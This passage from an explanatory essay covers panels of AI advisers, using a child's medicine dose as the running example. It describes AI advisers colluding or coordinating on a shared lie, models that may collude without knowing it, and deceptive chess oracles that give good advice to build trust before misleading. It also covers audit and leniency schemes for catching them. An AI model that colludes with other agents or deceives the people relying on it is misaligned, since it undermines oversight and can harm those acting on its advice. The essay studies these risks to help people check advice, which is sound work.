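If the parent investigates every conflict, one honest adviser can break up a false agreement, though it would lose a majority vote. The adviser has to know the right answer and must not see the others' replies first, since it might defer to them. Consensus sampling can also protect against some hostile models, but someone has to decide in advance how many models to assume are safe.

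The chance of having at least one honest adviser depends on whether the advisers' dishonesty has a shared cause. If each of five advisers is independently honest half the time, at least one is honest in 97% of cases. If there is also a 10% chance that a training method common to every developer has made every adviser deceptive, the figure falls to 87%, and adding more advisers cannot raise it above 90%.

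Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that current models differ in their willingness to object. But in those experiments, warnings to teammates usually failed once the system had accepted a cheat, so an honest adviser should send its objection to the parent rather than to the rest of the panel.

The idea of rewarding advisers for exposing one another comes from the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains why it may work less well for AI. People can easily reset or copy an agent, which erases its record and removes the threat of later punishment. Reports from AI agents can also be hard to verify. And if collusion is likely to last, one reward may not outweigh the gains from continuing it. In the cookie game, if there is a 90% chance of another day, the understanding is worth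 10 to each agent, so a reward for breaking it would have to exceed 8.

The same paper raises a deeper difficulty. Systems might collude without anything inside them that amounts to knowing about it, in which case an adviser would have no knowledge of the collusion to disclose.

### The same answers, different remedies

If three advisers all tell the parent 660 milligrams, they may have made the same error or they may be lying, and the parent can't tell which from the answers alone. A contributor to the online discussion *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* defines collusion as a secret agreement. That distinction is useful in principle, but advisers could also settle separately on the most obvious lie to tell, and then there would be no agreement to discover.

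Rewording the question can help show whether the advisers are mistaken or lying. If the parent adds that the child weighs 20 kilograms and all three advisers switch to 300, the missing unit probably caused the error. If they still say 660, they may share a deeper mistake or be lying. Comparing their answers to many questions could also help, because honest errors should be most common on difficult or ambiguous questions, and lies where they serve some purpose.

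The cause matters because several remedies for honest error do little against deception, and one could make it worse:

| Remedy | Against shared error | Against collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question | Often removes the cause | Leaves the motive in place |
| Give the advisers a reliable source | Fills gaps in their knowledge | They may already know the truth |
| Let the advisers discuss the answer | May correct a mistake that only some of them make | Gives them a way to coordinate |
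| Choose advisers with different training | Helps modestly | Makes one another's lies harder to predict |
| Use prepared test questions | Measures the error rate | Misses lies if the advisers recognise the test |
| Check a random sample of answers afterwards | Measures the error rate | Can also catch lies |
| Ask a pharmacist | Works if the pharmacist knows the answer | Works for the same reason |

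Anyone who can't tell which problem the panel has should choose a remedy that works for both. A parent with one urgent question about a dose can ask a pharmacist, as long as the pharmacist doesn't get the answer from the same three advisers. An organisation that asks many questions can check answers at random. If the panel lies on 1% of questions, thoroughly checking 300 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of catching at least one lie.

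## What people do with conflicting advice

When advisers disagree about a dose, a parent can investigate further, average the answers, trust the adviser that sounds more fluent or familiar, or pick the answer they wanted. Only investigating can uncover the mistake that caused the disagreement. When the advisers agree, the parent may become more confident than the agreement justifies.

### Panels of one, three and five

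In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what people do with several AI opinions. Each of 260 participants made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models whose reasons GPT-4o put into words. Each adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

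Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median score was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task. Always copying a single adviser would have scored 70%, so at least half the people with three advisers on the dating task would have done better by copying one.

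Participants reacted strongly to how the vote split. This table covers cases in which someone with five advisers at first disagreed with the majority, and gives the share in which that person switched:

| Task | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Advice improved accuracy when the vote was four to one but not when it was three to two. When a three-to-two majority was right, people who had started with the wrong answer switched in only 22% to 31% of cases. Confidence also fell on two of the three tasks. Sasahara and colleagues showed that good panels often look divided, but participants seem to have treated a close vote as a reason to ignore the panel.

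Participants who started with the right answer usually abandoned it when all three members of a panel agreed on a wrong one. They kept it 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one of the three advisers dissented, those figures rose to 60%, 75% and 65%. A lone dissenter probably helps people keep a right answer, although Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the splits at random, so the divided cases may have differed in other ways.

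### Agreement that persuades too much

Agreement is usually at least some evidence that advice is right, so it is hard to say how much confidence in it is too much. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, avoided this problem by making agreement uninformative. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that made one assessment from photographs, another from the car's specifications, and then gave combined advice. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched.

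People who could see that the assessments matched followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing that the assessments conflicted did not change people's decisions. The two assessments came from parts of one system, and people may treat separate advisers differently. Still, a visible disagreement may not make someone investigate.

People can find an answer reassuring even when only one AI system repeats it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people worked on questions with ChatGPT in two rounds and changed their answers in only 3 of 47 instances. Some became more confident, and one reason they gave was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. Repetition is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model often repeats its mistakes too.

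### Second opinions, always or on request

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model recommended an answer for each of 20 reviews and was right on 15. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's judgement of every review.

The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (*over-reliance*) but more likely to reject it when it was right (*under-reliance*). Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and decisions took longer. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model.

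The most contrary second opinions agreed with the AI on only 30% of the 20 reviews, so they disagreed on about 14. The AI was wrong on five, so at least nine of those objections were to correct recommendations. Someone who became warier after every objection would have rejected good advice more often than bad, which helps explain why accuracy did not improve.

In the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This is the best evidence here for investigating selectively, though people who choose to ask may be more careful in other ways.

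Participants in the first experiment can't have read the reviews very closely, because the reviews totaled at least 5,600 words and the median participant finished the whole task in under three minutes. The results may therefore apply more to people who glance at two verdicts than to a worried parent.

Arguing with the adviser is a less useful way to investigate than it seems. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who disagreed with them in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. The models validated the user in 85% of replies but maintained their original claim in 65%. A parent who objects to a dose of 660 milligrams may therefore get a sympathetic reply and the same dose. If the model does change the dose, the parent still needs to find out whether it did so because of a fact or because the parent objected.

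### Averages, style and wishful choices

Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research which found that people prefer to choose among opinions but rarely do better than a simple average. Averaging works well when estimates fall on both sides of the truth, because opposite errors cancel out. It works badly when one answer is badly wrong. The average of 300, 300 and 660 milligrams is 420, which is 40% over the child's limit and a dose that no adviser recommended. The median, 300, is safer here, but it would be 660 if two advisers had made the same mistake.

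The evidence on style is mixed. Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 people panels of three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the panel. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's written analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change accuracy or reliance either.

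Style can also change people's impressions without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a person or a language model. They rated the models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but gave similar amounts whether they were advised by a model, a person or no one. The rhetorical tricks in the detective-story debates did change verdicts, so style may matter more when someone has to choose between two arguments and can't check either.

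In the same donation experiment, participants rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or a model. This hints that people given conflicting answers may pick the one they wanted, but none of these experiments tested this directly. A tired parent who hopes to give the medicine now could easily judge the adviser that says yes to be the more sensible one.

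The way a parent asks can make this worse. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and measured how far the advice moved towards the user's stated position and how far towards the model's own. Models from different companies behaved very differently. A parent who writes "I think it's fine to give another dose" to three advisers may therefore get agreement that only repeats the parent's opinion, so it is better to leave that opinion out.

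### Why a doctor can add more than another model

A person is most useful to a panel when they make different mistakes from its other members. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a program to combine 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, covering 2,133 written cases. The physicians and models worked separately.

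A diagnosis scored 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, and each score was multiplied by a weight for the source's accuracy. Suppose a physician puts gout first, one model puts an infection first and gout second, and another puts arthritis first and gout second. With equal weights, gout scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, while the infection and arthritis score 1 each. If both models had put the infection first and gout second, the infection and gout would have tied.

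The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians. Adding a single physician still improved the result, as it did for each model alone. The model that missed the fewest diagnoses failed to list the right one in 34% of cases. An individual physician listed it in about 30% of those cases, even though physicians missed 49% of diagnoses themselves.

These figures imply that the physician and the best model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. That gives an error correlation ρ of about 0.3, so physicians and models share some errors. But the models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both diagnoses were wrong. The council of GPT-4 copies that answered medical licensing questions had no physician to correct the mistakes that all the copies made.

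Groups of five physicians did better still, listing the right diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a given model missed. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, had already found that pooling the separate diagnoses of as few as two physicians was more accurate than relying on one, and that groups of non-specialists could outperform individual specialists.

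The models in Zöller and colleagues' study are now old, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses. The editors who selected the cases may have left out many easy ones, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in a real clinic.

The more important limitation is that no physician had to decide what to do with a model's answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians read radiology cases with or without a model's advice. Their accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with a standard answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but chance could explain both differences. The form of the explanation had a large effect, so the way a model presents its advice can matter as well as whether the advice is right.

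Experts also follow wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions after seeing an AI system's suggested label. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* cites similar results for mammograms, which both experienced and inexperienced readers misread after incorrect recommendations. Someone who rings a pharmacist for an independent answer should therefore ask "What is the most a 20-kilogram child can take?" before mentioning that three AI systems said 660 milligrams, because hearing that figure first may influence the pharmacist.

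### When experts get too many alarms

Experts also have limited time and attention. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers and four checkers, raising an alarm at the first objection produced 357 alarms, and waiting for a second objection produced 79. If a pharmacist spends five minutes on each alarm, the first rule takes about 30 hours and the second less than seven.

The extra alarms can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the pharmacist corrects 95% of the 29 real errors among the 79 alarms, or about 28. With the first rule's 357 alarms, more than nine in ten of them false, the pharmacist may start to skim. If the share corrected falls to 90%, the pharmacist corrects only 27 of the 30 real errors flagged, so the more sensitive rule leaves more errors in place. This drop is hypothetical, but it shows that a small loss of attention can cancel the benefit of the extra alarms.

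Zöller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking for another expert's opinion only when the first physician disagrees with the combined models or has little confidence. This would save a lot of work but miss the errors that the physician and the models share.

### Chess players with deceptive advisers

In all these experiments, the advisers were trying to be right or at least had no motive to mislead. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to study what people should do when an adviser may want to mislead them. A player would receive advice from an oracle that is much better at chess. The oracle might want the player to win or to lose, and the player would know only the odds of each. In another version, the player would get several pieces of advice at once, most of them from deceptive oracles.

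The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to one an oracle proposed. This would show whether the advice had changed the decision. Researchers could also measure how likely it must be that an oracle is friendly before the player benefits from listening to it.

Sometimes that probability is very low. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and an oracle that knows where it is points to one of them. A random guess wins 10% of the time, while following the oracle wins whenever it is friendly, so the oracle is worth following if there is more than a 10% chance that it is friendly. Being misled is no worse than guessing wrong. In chess, however, a deceptive suggestion can ruin a good position, so the player needs a better reason to follow advice. The parent who can safely wait is in a similar situation.

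A deceptive adviser may need to lie only once or twice. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong chess program advised a weaker one during a game. The weaker program's average score, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, rose from 0.51 to as much as 0.71 with one well-timed move from the adviser, and to 0.82 with two. A single bad move at the right moment could presumably do comparable damage, so a record of good advice is weak evidence that an adviser is honest.

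*Deception Chess* is the organiser's account of a November 2023 game in which volunteers tried a version of this with human advisers. A weaker player faced a computer with advice from one honest and two deceptive advisers. The player won, but afterwards put a 70% probability on one of the deceivers being the honest adviser. The player had concentrated on judging moves instead of working out who was lying.

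The win is weak evidence that people can handle deceptive advice. The gap in skill between the player and the advisers was smaller than the organiser had wanted. The deceivers also gave mostly good advice early on to build trust, and the game ended before they could exploit it. One deceiver invented a danger to the player's queen to discredit a move that the honest adviser supported. The danger was real, so the lie saved the player from a serious mistake. Later, the honest adviser suggested a winning sacrifice, but everyone else found it too suspicious. Miller and colleagues had anticipated that a friendly oracle might have to suggest moves that both are strong and look strong to the player.

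A second game, with a near-beginner, had the opposite result. With time running out, the player followed a deceptive adviser into a capture that the honest one had called a horrible blunder, and lost. Afterwards the player was sure that this adviser had been lying. The organiser never ran a third game. Two games can't show how often people would succeed, but they do show that choosing good moves and recognising a liar are separate skills, since the first player chose good moves after trusting the wrong adviser and the second recognised a liar but still made the losing move.

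### A procedure for one important question

The evidence supports a procedure that spends most of its effort on the claim behind a conflict. For the child's dose, it would run as follows:

| Step | What the parent does | Whether researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a view | Notes an estimate and how sure they are before reading any advice | Partly: making people think before they accept AI advice has reduced over-reliance |
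| 2. Collect isolated answers | Asks each adviser in a fresh session, with the weight in kilograms and no hint of the parent's view | Partly: pooling separate diagnoses improved accuracy |
| 3. Find where the answers part | Traces 300 and 660 back to different weights | No |
| 4. Check that claim | Reads the scales and the label, or rings a pharmacist | Not as a step after comparing AI answers |
| 5. Record the reason | Writes down why one answer was accepted | No |

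None of the experiments tested all five steps together. The first step has some support from research on *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves before they can accept an AI system's advice. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Tsuchiya and Baba had every participant answer first, so their results can't show what difference answering first made. A parent with no idea of the right dose can still write down what would settle the question, such as the limit per kilogram on the label.

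The third step matters because seeing a conflict did not help the car buyers spot wrong advice. A parent who would struggle to choose between 300 and 660 can easily say whether the child weighs 20 kilograms or 44. If the advisers rely on different claims that the parent can't check, the parent asks the pharmacist about those claims without mentioning the advisers' conclusions.

If all the advisers agree, the parent has no disputed claim to check and should instead check the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong. The parent should choose that claim before reading the answers, because agreement makes further checking seem unnecessary. For a dose, it is usually the child's weight or the limit per kilogram.

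The record can be a single line giving a reason that another adult can check, such as "The label allows 15 milligrams per kilogram and the child weighs 20 kilograms." If the line is only "Two of the three said so," that adult needs to look at the label before anyone gives the dose.
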